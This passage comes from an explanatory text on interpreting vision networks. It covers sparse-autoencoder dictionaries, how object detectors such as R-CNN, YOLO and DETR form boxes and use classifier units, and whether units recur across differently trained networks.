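*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. The method collects the positions where a unit is most active and records how much each unit in the previous layer contributes at each position. A clustering program groups positions with similar contributions, so a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans should produce three groups. The method then divides the unit's incoming weights among new subunits, one per group, whose values always add up to the original unit's value. It is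 designed for convolutional networks and transformers. Because it starts from the strongest activations, it may miss meanings that appear only at weaker activations.

Splitting units separates features that share a unit, but it doesn't reunite a feature spread over several units. In the lamp, boat and cow example, it could divide u₁ into a lamp part and a cow part, and u₂ into a boat part and another cow part, which would leave the cow feature in two pieces. An autoencoder could represent the cow feature with a single direction, but it would reproduce the original activations imperfectly.

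Another approach is to build the network with sparse features from the start, as *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) does with a convolutional network for images of galaxies. This approach avoids having to approximate an existing network, but it can't explain how AlexNet or InceptionV1 works, because those networks were trained without the sparsity constraint.

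### More than one possible dictionary

The features an autoencoder learns, often called its dictionary, depend on choices the researcher makes, such as the value of λ, whereas a network's units are the same whoever studies it. Gorton's double-curve feature shrank when λ increased, and the main reason to prefer the larger λ was that Gorton already suspected the feature was a mistake.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. A small dictionary might have a single feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for terriers, spaniels and hounds and none for dogs in general. The penalty encourages splitting because it is usually larger when a terrier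 is described with both a "dog" feature and a "terrier" feature than with one feature that points straight at terriers. In the same way, it was larger for lamp and boat together than for the cow feature.

It is then unclear whether the network has a feature for dogs. The larger dictionary may copy the activations more accurately, but that doesn't mean later layers use its features. Training the same kind of autoencoder again can also give different features. Bağcı and colleagues list standard sparse autoencoders as unstable across repeated runs, but one newer variant as stable.

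A feature from one dictionary can still be real in the sense that experiments can confirm what it responds to. Gorton's new curve detectors, for example, respond to drawn curves at particular orientations, and anyone can check this without accepting the rest of the dictionary. Claims about the whole set are harder to defend. A count of 2,000 features in a layer may only reflect the dictionary size the researcher chose, and a circuit drawn between features may change when someone trains a larger autoencoder on the same layer.

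## Units inside networks trained to locate objects

Most of the units and directions discussed so far come from classifiers. A detection system must also draw a box around each object that belongs to one of its categories. It does this partly with the same units that classification uses and partly through steps that involve no units.

### How a detector produces boxes

R-CNN, an early detector built around AlexNet, keeps the steps separate, which makes them easy to follow. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe them as follows:

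1. A conventional program, selective search, proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object of any kind.
2. The system stretches or squeezes each region to 227×227 pixels and passes it through the network.
3. For each kind of object, a linear classifier turns the network's activations into a score.
4. A second linear formula adjusts the position and size of the box.
5. A fixed rule discards duplicates.

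The adjustment in step 4 starts from a proposed box with its centre at (P_x, P_y), width P_w and height P_h. The horizontal part of the new box is

new centre = P_x + P_w · d_x

new width = P_w · e^(d_w)

and the vertical part works the same way. Each d is a weighted sum of the 9,216 activations in the last convolutional stage (256 units at 6×6 positions). Suppose the proposed box is 60 pixels wide with its centre at 100, and the formula gives d_x = 0.1 and d_w = 0.2. The centre then moves to 106 and the width grows to about 73 pixels. Because the changes are proportional, the same weights can correct the box around a large nearby dog and a small distant one.

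The rule in step 5 is called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box for a category, deletes every other box of that category whose intersection over union (IoU) with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains. This can also delete correct boxes. For example, if the boxes around two horses are the same size and offset horizontally by a quarter of their width, their IoU is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of them.

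### Region-based and single-pass designs

R-CNN is slow because it runs the network separately on every region. Proposing the regions and computing their activations took 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor. Faster R-CNN, from 2015, runs the convolutional layers once over the whole image. A small network then proposes regions from the resulting feature maps, and a second stage classifies each region and adjusts its box.

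YOLO ("you only look once") and SSD ("single shot detector"), which also date from 2015, have no separate proposal stage. They predict class scores and box coordinates directly at many positions in the feature maps. SSD does this on feature maps of several resolutions, so it can detect large objects on coarse maps and small objects on fine ones. Both originally used non-maximum suppression to remove duplicate detections.

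Later versions of YOLO still consist mainly of convolutions, although some add attention, the central operation in transformers. DETR, from 2020, puts a transformer on top of a convolutional network and trains both together to produce one box per object, so it needs no separate rule for removing duplicate boxes. Many current detectors combine convolutions with attention, so explaining their convolutional units would explain only part of what they do.

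### What R-CNN takes from a classifier

Girshick and colleagues first trained AlexNet to classify ImageNet photographs. They then fine-tuned it, or continued its training on a new task, using image regions from PASCAL VOC. In this collection, people have drawn boxes around 20 kinds of object.

Girshick and colleagues used single units from the last convolutional stage as detectors to see what the network had learned. They recorded each unit's activation for about 10 million regions from photographs the network had not been trained on, sorted the regions by activation, removed duplicates and displayed the top ones. One unit responded to people, one to text, one to red blobs, and another to dogs' faces as well as arrays of dots. They concluded that the layer combines a small number of units tuned to particular classes with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material.

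The displays contain only 16 or 24 regions per unit, an even smaller fraction of the collection than in the 2014 lamp study, so they say nothing about the people or text that a unit misses. The comparison of whole layers is stronger evidence. The researchers trained the linear classifiers of step 3 on activations from different layers and measured mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over the 20 kinds of object:

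| Layer supplying the activations | Network trained only on ImageNet | Network fine-tuned on PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional stage | 44.2% | 47.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Second fully connected layer | 44.7% | 54.2% |

R-CNN's convolutional layers contain only 6% of the network's parameters, but their features reach 44.2% mean average precision before the network is trained on any boxes. Much of the information R-CNN uses to tell objects apart is therefore already in a classifier's convolutional units. Fine-tuning improved results by only 3 points with features from the last convolutional stage, compared with 7 and 9.5 points with features from the two fully connected layers.

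Agrawal and colleagues, including Girshick, found the same pattern when they measured how selective units were for the 20 kinds of object. Fine-tuning on the smaller PASCAL set changed selectivity significantly only in the two fully connected layers. Fine-tuning only those two layers gave a mean average precision of 53.3%, compared with 54.1% for fine-tuning the whole network. With roughly three times as many training boxes, the figures were 56.0% and 59.2%. Changes to the convolutional units seem to matter more when there is more detection data, so a detector trained on a much larger collection may differ more from a classifier than R-CNN does.

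These figures exclude the adjustment of the boxes, which raised the best result in the table from 54.2% to 58.5%. Before the adjustment, R-CNN's most common error was misplacing boxes. Girshick and colleagues suspect that this was partly because training to classify whole images had made the network insensitive to position. If so, a property that makes a unit useful for classification can make it less useful for drawing boxes.

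### How many units each kind of object needs

Agrawal and colleagues also tested how many of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage a classifier needs to recognise each kind of object. The figures given earlier, such as 15 units for people and 100 for cows, were for the network before fine-tuning and for reaching 90% of the performance of all the units. The full results include a lower target and the fine-tuned network:

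| Object | Units for 50%, before → after fine-tuning | Units for 90%, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 → 1 | 15 → 10 |
| Bicycle | 3 → 1 | 35 → 30 |
| Cat | 2 → 2 | 20 → 20 |
| Horse | 10 → 15 | 45 → 30 |
| Cow | 15 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Bird | 15 → 20 | 80 → 80 |
| Sofa | 25 → 15 | 100 → 80 |

Training on the detection task reduced the number of units needed for 90% of full performance from about 49 to about 42, averaged over all 20 kinds of object. This made the code slightly more compact, but it did not produce one unit for each kind of object. A single unit achieves half of the full performance at detecting people, but the other half requires at least nine more.

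These counts are approximate because the researchers tried only certain set sizes, going from 50 to 80 to 100. They also added units in order of their weights in a classifier trained on all 256, and fewer units might be enough if chosen another way. The researchers found little overlap between the 50 most useful units for different kinds of object, though related kinds were more likely to share units. Low overlap is compatible with a distributed code, since each kind of object can have its own large group of units.

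The more serious limitation is that the classifiers received images already cropped to the boxes that people had drawn, and used only each unit's highest activation in the crop. The counts therefore measure how many units it takes to recognise a cow inside a correct box, not how many it takes to find the cow.

A further test did use the complete detection task. Replacing every activation above zero with 1 lowered mean average precision from 47.6% to 45.7%, a far smaller loss than the one from discarding positions, described earlier. Which units are active, and where, is apparently enough for most of R-CNN's performance. However, the researchers trained new classifiers on the simplified activations, so this does not show that the original later layers could work without differences in activation strength.

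### Object parts in a detection network

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues searched for units that respond to object parts in a network that Girshick's group had fine-tuned for detection. Their results depended heavily on an extra program that worked out a box from the position of a unit's strongest activation and the activations around it. With this program, the mean average precision of the best single unit for each part was 19.0%. Without it, the figure was 6.1%, because the box was then the unit's receptive field, a fixed square usually much bigger than an ear or a leg.

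A unit's response can therefore show roughly where a wheel is without showing how wide or tall it is. Surrounding activations help recover the size, but the researchers did this with a program they had trained on labelled parts, so the network itself may not make the same calculation.

They also compared networks trained for different tasks. These are the average scores of the selected groups of units in the last convolutional stage:

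| Network | Trained for | Average precision over 105 parts |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Scenes | 18.1% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet classification | 23.2% |
| AlexNet | Classification, then detection | 24.2% |
| VGG-16 | Classification, then detection | 26.1% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classification | 22.1% |

Detection training improved AlexNet by one point and VGG-16 by four. Like the results for whole objects, this suggests that the detector's units are mostly refined versions of the classifier's.

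In a separate experiment, two expert annotators looked at the ten images that most activated each of AlexNet's 256 units for each kind of object. They judged whether the active regions showed the same thing in at least seven of the ten. On average, 7% of the units matched a part of the object, 3% a background such as grass, and 10% something else, such as a colour or several parts together. One unit matched wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats.

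By this test, 59 of the 105 labelled parts had a matching unit. Only 34 had passed the stricter test, which counted misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes over the whole dataset, even though it accepted groups of units as well as single ones. The researchers suggest that earlier reports of part detectors were too optimistic because they were based on only a few strong activations. Gale raises the same objection to the lamp and butterfly units.

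To find out which units the network used, the researchers set each one to zero and measured the fall in the correct object's score. An average of nine units per kind of object passed their threshold of two standard deviations. That count is not very informative, because about six of 256 values would exceed the threshold if the effects followed a bell curve around zero. Removing units together was more informative. The average score, 69.2 with every unit in place, fell by 48.6 when the researchers removed the nine or so selected units and by 28.8 when they removed the other 247 or so.

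Annotators had matched 40% of the selected units, the ones that mattered most, to a part, compared with 7% of all units. Most of the selected units still did not correspond to a single part. As in Agrawal's counts, the test used cropped objects, so it measures how much the units help to name an object, not to find it.

The researchers also blacked out parts of the photographs. Parts whose removal did more damage tended to have better detectors inside the network (a correlation of 0.65), which they took as evidence that the network learns the parts that are useful for its task. But larger parts both did more damage when removed (0.87) and had better detectors (0.7). After controlling for size with a partial correlation, the 0.65 falls to about 0.1. The results therefore provide little evidence that a part's usefulness, apart from its size, affects how well the network detects it.

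### Location in a classifier's last layer

A classifier can also indicate where an object is, without any training on boxes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each unit's final feature map and then calculate a category's score from the averages. If f_k(x, y) is the activation of unit k at position (x, y), and w_k is the unit's weight for the category, the class activation map is

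M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Summing the map over all positions gives the category's score, up to a constant, so the map shows exactly how much each position in the last convolutional layer contributes to that score. A position with high values for a snout unit and a fur unit would contribute a lot to the "dog" score if both units had large positive weights.

The researchers drew a box around the largest connected region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. They did this for the network's top five predictions and counted an image as correct if one prediction had both the right category and a well-placed box. Their modified GoogLeNet failed on 43.0% of the validation images. The right category was missing from its five predictions on only 13.2%, so on about 30% of the images it predicted the right category but misplaced the box.

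On the test images, the error was 42.9%, or 37.1% when the researchers offered tight and loose boxes for the best guesses. The lower figure is close to the 34.2% error of AlexNet trained with boxes, but well above the 26.7% of GoogLeNet trained with boxes. The last layer of a classifier carries information about location, but it is considerably less precise than the same design can provide when trained to locate objects.

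Taking each unit's highest activation across positions instead of its average also raised the error slightly, from 13.2% to 13.9% for classification and from 43.0% to 45.3% for localisation. Zhou and colleagues explain that averaging encourages the network to respond to the whole object, whereas the maximum can be high even if the network responds only to the object's most distinctive part.

Boxing the largest above-threshold region of a map is still not object detection, because it can miss or merge objects of the same class. Suppose one row of a map for cows reads 0, 8, 10, 7, 0, 6, 6, 0, with one cow at each group of high values. A threshold of 2 leaves two regions, and the method boxes only the larger one. If the cows stand closer together, the row might read 0, 8, 10, 7, 6, 6, 0, 0, and the method draws one box around both because the map doesn't mark where one cow ends and the next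 begins.

The map also does not show how earlier layers computed each unit's activation. It can show that a unit contributed to "cow" at the left of the image, but the unit has a large receptive field, so a bright spot there does not identify the pixels that produced it.

### Background objects in YOLO

Newer studies trace the predictions of complete detectors back to their internal channels. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, did this for YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, both trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes with boxed objects. They started from the class score of one predicted box and passed it backwards through the network, dividing it among the units in proportion to their contributions:

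relevance passed from unit j to unit i = (contribution of i to j / total contribution to j) × relevance of j

If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 4.5 and 1.5 of that relevance. The researchers then added up relevance over positions to get one value per channel and treated each channel as a separate concept.

They tested these values by switching off channels in order of relevance and measuring the change in the box's class score. With the best variant of the method, their measure of the total change was 2.39 for YOLOv5 and 1.45 for YOLOv6. When they switched off the most active channels first, it was at most 1.46 and 1.00. Activation is a poorer guide here because a photograph often contains several objects, so a channel may be highly active because of a rider when the box being scored is around the horse.

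The class score also depended on many channels. Accounting for 80% of the relevance took 35% to 53% of the channels in the YOLOv5 variants and 18% to 27% in the YOLOv6 variants. A diagram of three or four channels would therefore leave out much of what contributes to a typical prediction.

Dreyer and colleagues looked for channels that respond to the background by calculating how much of each channel's positive relevance fell outside the object's box. The results varied by object category. One channel in YOLOv6, for example, responded to a wave-like texture found in the blankets on beds and the feathers of birds, which are part of the object, and in the water around boats, which is background.

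Some frisbee predictions relied on channels for dogs. When the researchers painted the dog out of one photograph, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in photographs with a dog and had no significant effect in those without one. This is good evidence that the channels carry information about dogs to the frisbee score, but the effect is small. If the score before conversion to a probability were 2, a 6% reduction would lower the probability only from 88% to 87%. Painting out the dog may have had a larger effect because other channels also carry information about it, or because that frisbee was already close to the detection threshold.

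Surfboard detection depended more on people than person detection did on surfboards. In the training photographs, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. In some cases, switching off three background channels was enough to make YOLOv6 miss a surfboard.

All these explanations start from a box that the detector has already proposed. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that places objects against different backgrounds, suggests that context also affects whether a box is proposed. When the background changed, detectors made fewer predictions, and the pattern fitted a drop in the number of candidate boxes better than a drop in confidence. Detectors performed best when the object was moderately typical of the background, and worse when the pairing was unlikely or very typical. *ContextShift* tests behaviour and does not examine units, but if a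 candidate box never forms, an analysis that starts from a finished box's class score will miss the cause.

### Directions in detectors and explanations of missed objects

Treating every channel as a concept has the disadvantages discussed earlier for single units. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) instead learns a direction from examples and then tests how much a particular detection depends on it.

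Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, examined how reliable such directions are, in classifiers and in detectors including YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN. To find a direction for a concept such as "pedestrian head", they trained a linear classifier to separate activations for that concept from activations for other concepts. Its weights form the direction. They repeated the training with different starting conditions and calculated

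stability = average F1-score × average cosine similarity between runs

The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well the directions separate the concept from others. The cosine measures how similar the directions from repeated training are. If every run had an F1-score of 0.9 for heads but the cosine was 0.3, the stability would be only 0.27. The directions can differ this much when there are few examples, because many directions may separate them equally well.

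Mikriukov and colleagues found that aggregating activations to reduce the number of dimensions made the directions more stable. Averaging over positions is one way to aggregate them, but it discards the location information that R-CNN needed most for detection.

The researchers can also use their method to investigate an object that the detector missed. Before non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes, a detector usually produces boxes covering every part of the image, most of them with low scores. The researchers mark where the missing object is, choose the raw box that overlaps it most, and calculate how much that box's class score depends on each concept. If the score is low, the analysis may show which concepts had little influence. If the score is high but non-maximum suppression deleted the box, the detector missed the object because of that deletion.

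### Box size, duplicates and crowds

The studies of R-CNN and YOLO mainly examine which object a region or box contains. Dreyer and colleagues start their analysis from the class score and leave out the four numbers that set the box's position and size. Mikriukov and colleagues also use only class scores, though they note that some detectors have a separate score for whether a box contains any object, which could be another starting point.

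R-CNN's correction to a box's width is a weighted sum of activations in the last convolutional stage, so a researcher could read off which units make a box wider and at which positions. For one kind of object, the four corrections together use 36,864 weights. Girshick and colleagues give the formula and its effect on accuracy but do not interpret the individual weights. Even a complete reading of these weights would explain only the final correction, because selective search has already supplied a roughly correct box.

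R-CNN removes duplicate boxes with a few lines of ordinary code, so this step needs no explanation in terms of neurons. The same rule largely determines how many objects R-CNN reports, since it counts the boxes left above a chosen score. If R-CNN reports one horse instead of two, its units may have responded correctly to both, and the rule may have removed one box because the two had an IoU of 0.6 and the threshold was 0.5.

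A system like DETR learns during training to produce one box per object, so its weights have to do what a fixed rule does in R-CNN. Explaining how the system counts horses or separates two that overlap would therefore require an account of its internal computation. A catalogue of units for horses' heads and legs would not provide one, because those units would be active for both animals.

Sparse autoencoders could help find features involved in these steps. Gorton and Bozoukov applied them to a classifier, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends them to vision transformers, aiming to find features that people can interpret and test by intervening. The method needs only a layer's activations, so it would also suit a detector's layers. Tests would have to measure more than class scores. If a feature is thought to separate neighbouring objects,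 researchers could suppress it in photographs of two overlapping horses and check whether the two boxes merge while the label "horse" stays the same.

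## Whether the same units appear in other networks

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training photographs end up with different weights. Unit 150 in one VGG-16 matched aeroplanes, but unit 150 in a second VGG-16 will probably respond to something else, because nothing in training ties a unit's number to a pattern. The second network might have its aeroplane unit at number 37, or have none. If units did not recur, an explanation based on units of how a detector separates two horses would no longer apply once engineers retrained it.

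At one extreme, according to Olah and colleagues, the same features form in every network, and researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. At the other, most features don't recur, and researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

### Matching units between training runs

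The simplest comparison is between networks that differ only in their starting weights. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNets on ImageNet in this way, and all four reached almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). The researchers ran the same photographs through two of them and compared every unit in a layer of the first with every unit in the same layer of the second, using the correlation

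r = average of (a − μ_a)(b − μ_b) / (σ_a σ_b)

Here a and b are the two units' activations at the same position in the same photograph, μ is a unit's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. The result doesn't depend on the scale of either unit's activations. These are the shares of units in the first network with a counterpart above 0.5 in the second:

| Layer | Units | Share with a counterpart | Approximate number |
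|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 83% | 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 63% | 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 37% | 142 |
| conv4 | 384 | 8% | 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 25% | 64 |

Altogether, about 35% of the convolutional units have a counterpart. The threshold is lenient, because at a correlation of 0.5, a straight-line prediction from one unit accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. However, the best pairs were nearly identical, and a different measure of similarity (mutual information) gave much the same pairs.

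Some units may lack a counterpart because the two networks divide the same features differently. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that represents human faces with six units and another that uses five. To test this, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict a conv1 unit fairly well, and 2.5 were enough in conv2.

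In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The lowest average error in conv1 was 0.16, rising to 0.52 under the heaviest penalty, while in conv4 it was already 0.42 and rose only to 0.49. If conv4 held the same features in both networks, only mixed differently, a weighted sum of one network's units should have predicted the other's much better. The researchers don't know whether the networks had learned different features or the fitting procedure had failed. They also compared only units in the same layer, so a conv4 unit whose counterpart was in conv3 would count as unmatched.

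The 2014 lamp units were in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where three quarters of the units had no counterpart above 0.5, although the two networks shared a design and a set of photographs. The study doesn't break the matches down by what the units respond to, so object-selective units could be over-represented in the quarter that had counterparts.

### Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

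Researchers widely accept that networks trained on natural photographs develop Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle, in their first layer. Olah and colleagues looked for recurring units a few layers deeper. They report finding both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of the receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, as often happens where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background.

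Curve detectors were not very surprising because, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes, biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. Olah's group had not anticipated high-low frequency detectors, so their recurrence is harder to attribute to researchers seeing what they expected. The group also saw some low-level features form in networks trained on Places instead of ImageNet, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

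Olah and colleagues call this evidence "anecdotal". Their essay shows examples from each network, but it doesn't measure how closely the examples match or count the features that fail to recur. They suspect that universality is true in general, but leave open whether these low-level features are typical or exceptional.

Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention instead of convolution, seem to learn some of the same features as convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on three such models and labelled about 6,600 features by hand, including edges, curves and low-frequency textures like those in convolutional networks. The paper draws this comparison as an analogy and does not measure how closely the features match. The features are also learned directions rather than single units,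 and raters found the directions easier to interpret at every layer.

### Matching units across different designs

Layers in a ResNet and a transformer don't correspond, so a comparison between them has to consider units from all layers. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, did this for five recognition networks and three image generators. Three of the recognition networks were ResNet-50s, trained with category labels, with captions or without labels, and two were vision transformers. The method has four steps:

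1. A generator produces 1,600 images, and the recognition networks process them.
2. A program enlarges the feature maps to a common size and correlates every unit in the generator with every unit in each recognition network, over all images and positions.
3. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
4. Units in different networks that match the same generator unit form a Rosetta Neuron, and the program groups similar ones into concepts.

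About 50 concepts typically emerged. In pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, they included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. This is better evidence for object-related units than the comparison of curve detectors across four networks, because some of these units respond to whole objects or parts and recur across networks with very different designs.

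The paper doesn't report what share of the units matched. The share is probably small, because a ResNet-50 has thousands of units. Unlike the rule in *Convergent Learning*, the paper's matching rule has no minimum correlation, so two units can be each other's closest matches and still be only weakly correlated.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, compared units in recognition models with units in image generators on 50,000 generated images. Two units counted as a match only if each was the other's closest match. All the models were transformers rather than convolutional networks, with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. As a check, the researchers shuffled the positions in one model so that its activations no longer lined up with the other's. Only about 20 to 100 matches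 remained, and the number did not grow steadily with model size. Untrained networks also produced few matches.

In the trained vision models, the number of shared units R grew with the total number x as

R = c·x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

A model with ten times as many units has roughly three to five times as many shared units, so the shared fraction falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Most units have no match, and this majority grows as models get larger.

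Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with superposition. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of feature number r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. A network of N units then maximises

Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where s_r measures how cleanly a single unit isolates feature r, and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean unit cleaner brings little benefit. In the solution, the number of features with a clean unit of their own grows as N^(1/β). With β = 2, for example, four times as many units isolate twice as many features. The other features stay mixed together, in combinations that differ from one network to the next, so their units are hard to match.

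This account was designed to explain growth slower than N, so that growth is only weak evidence for it. A better test is its prediction that shared units become purer as models grow. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged units from the 20 images that activated them most. As models grew, it rated a larger fraction of the shared units, and a smaller fraction of the others, as responding to a single thing. That agrees with the prediction, but top images make units look more selective than they are, and an earlier human study found larger and newer networks no easier to interpret. The 2026 study also includes no convolutional networks, so it is unclear whether ResNets would follow the same law as they grow.

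### Whether matched units compute the same thing

Two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects fur texture and one that detects dogs' bodies by a more sophisticated method. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, including 100 of dogs and 50 of other furry animals. The dog unit outputs 1 for the dogs, the fur unit outputs 1 for all 150 furry animals, and both output 0 otherwise. Their correlation is 0.79, far above the threshold in *Convergent Learning*, but a fur coat would activate only the fur unit.

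The problem is worse in a narrow collection of images. *Rosetta Neurons* includes a set of concepts found in images of briards, a long-haired breed of dog, where fur and dogs' bodies appear in almost exactly the same places. In one match from that set, units in a generator and a ResNet-50 both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible in the picture. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that the units may rely on context that usually accompanies a tongue. They behave alike, but "tongue detector" would be the wrong name for both.

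Testing a unit on images of fur coats and hairless dogs would help determine whether it responds to fur or to dogs. Such tests are much easier for curves than for dogs because researchers can draw curves.

Comparing the weights would provide stronger evidence. Olah and colleagues propose finding analogous features across several layers of several networks and checking that the same pattern of weights connects them. A fur unit should receive input from texture units at every position, whereas a unit for dogs' bodies should require a head at one end and legs below. As of 2020, they had not made this comparison.

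The test is much more practical in early layers because the input units need counterparts too. If the matching rates in *Convergent Learning* applied to each input independently, a unit with three important inputs would have counterparts for all three 57% of the time if they came from conv1, but only 0.05% of the time if they came from conv4. Real matches are unlikely to be independent, and the units that matter most may match more often, but a researcher would still run out of matched inputs quickly. Matching directions instead of units might help.

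Researchers could also remove both units and compare which classes become harder to recognise. Removing a fur unit should impair the recognition of cats and bears as well as dogs. The 2018 ablation study by Zhou's group provides some evidence of this kind. Its program used the concepts a unit matched to predict which class would be most impaired by removing that unit. The program did far better than chance on copies of the network it had not learned from, so units with similar responses must often have similar uses in different copies.

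That result is the best evidence here that object-selective units recur across networks in function as well as in appearance. But most of the predictions were wrong, and the copies all had the same design. It is also hard to interpret differences in how much harm removing a unit does. If one network has five face units and another has six, removing a face unit may do more harm in the first, even if the two units compute the same thing.

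### Shared objects without shared units

The final layers of different networks have more in common than matching single units suggests. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. The comparison used each model's activations to 22,248 photographs of everyday objects, taken from the layer before the output.

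For each model, they calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs, and split the resulting table into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number that is zero or higher. In one dimension, the numbers might be high for animals and low for everything else. Because the method uses only similarities between photographs, rotating a layer's axes would not change the result. The method can therefore detect shared information even if two networks spread it over their units differently.

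The researchers then paired the dimensions of each model with those of every other model and scored how well each dimension recurred, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match in every other model. The highest score was 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on the same model typically agreed only to 0.84, so a score of 1 was not a realistic target.

People who looked at the top 64 photographs for each of a sample of dimensions found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions reflected an object or concept, alone or together with a visual property such as colour. In late layers, therefore, what recurs most across networks is the kind of content that object-selective units are supposed to represent. This complicates the idea that different networks represent edges similarly but objects differently.

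Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, design made no significant difference to how widely dimensions were shared, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The training task mattered more in one comparison of ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks. Those that classified objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least. The photographs may also favour shared object dimensions, since the collection was built from 1,854 object categories. Mahner and colleagues found that dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to its similarities as the shared ones did.

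These results are compatible with the low matching rates in AlexNet's deeper layers. Two networks can both place photographs of lamps close together even if one uses a few lamp units and the other uses a mixture of fifty units. The rotation experiment by Zhou's group showed that classification doesn't require any particular arrangement. Finding a lamp unit in one network is therefore good reason to expect that another well-trained network also distinguishes lamps from other objects, but much weaker reason to expect that it does so with a single unit.

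## From single units to the whole network

In his 2020 talk on circuits, Olah said his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. He added that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and challenged researchers to understand one completely.

### How much of InceptionV1 had an explanation

The group's catalogue of early vision covers the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers and sorts them into families. Most units in the first layer respond to edges or to contrasts between colours. Those in the second respond to similar patterns but are less sensitive to exact position. About a quarter of the units in the third layer respond to lines, and others respond to tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer adds units that respond to fuller curves, small circles and triangles, and the fifth adds units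 for object boundaries, parting fur and the first crude heads.

If 80% coverage means 80% of these 1,056 units, the group understood about 845 of them. The other 2,155 or so of the 3,000 understood units are then among the remaining 8,900 or so, which is roughly 24% coverage in the layers that contain the units for dog heads and cars. The 7,000 unexplained units are probably harder to explain than the 3,000, because the group had systematically analysed thousands of units and could not explain these.

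The units described as "understood" have also been studied in very different depth. Some units in the catalogue have a whole article to themselves, but many received only a few minutes of attention. The group suspects that some families of units are real, but describes others as categories of convenience or says it has little confidence in them. Many units in the fifth layer fit no neat category, because they can't be described simply in terms of lines and colours but are not yet specific to any object.

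Later methods cover more units but explain each one less. Network Dissection can label a whole layer automatically, but single-concept labels accounted for only 14% of the peak active area in ResNet-18. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to deeper layers of InceptionV1, but the studies described earlier gave examples rather than a catalogue. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), concludes that most current research addresses only parts of the task of reverse-engineering a network and falls short of understanding the whole.

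### The case that local findings add up

Olah and colleagues defend starting with small parts of a network because the whole is so complicated that it is hard to say anything about its behaviour that is both precise and reliably true. A small circuit is easier to test, because someone who understands it should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. If the circuit is small enough, the prediction can be worked out mathematically. They suggest that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a network's behaviour into statements about circuits.

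Take the claim that InceptionV1 recognises cars partly by finding windows above wheels. It breaks down into four smaller claims:

- certain units respond to windows and wheels;
- the car unit combines them in the right arrangement;
- the next layer, which spreads the car signal over dog units, preserves it;
- the output units for kinds of car use it.

Researchers could test each claim by changing the relevant weights. Olah ran this kind of test by removing the unit for right-facing dog heads.

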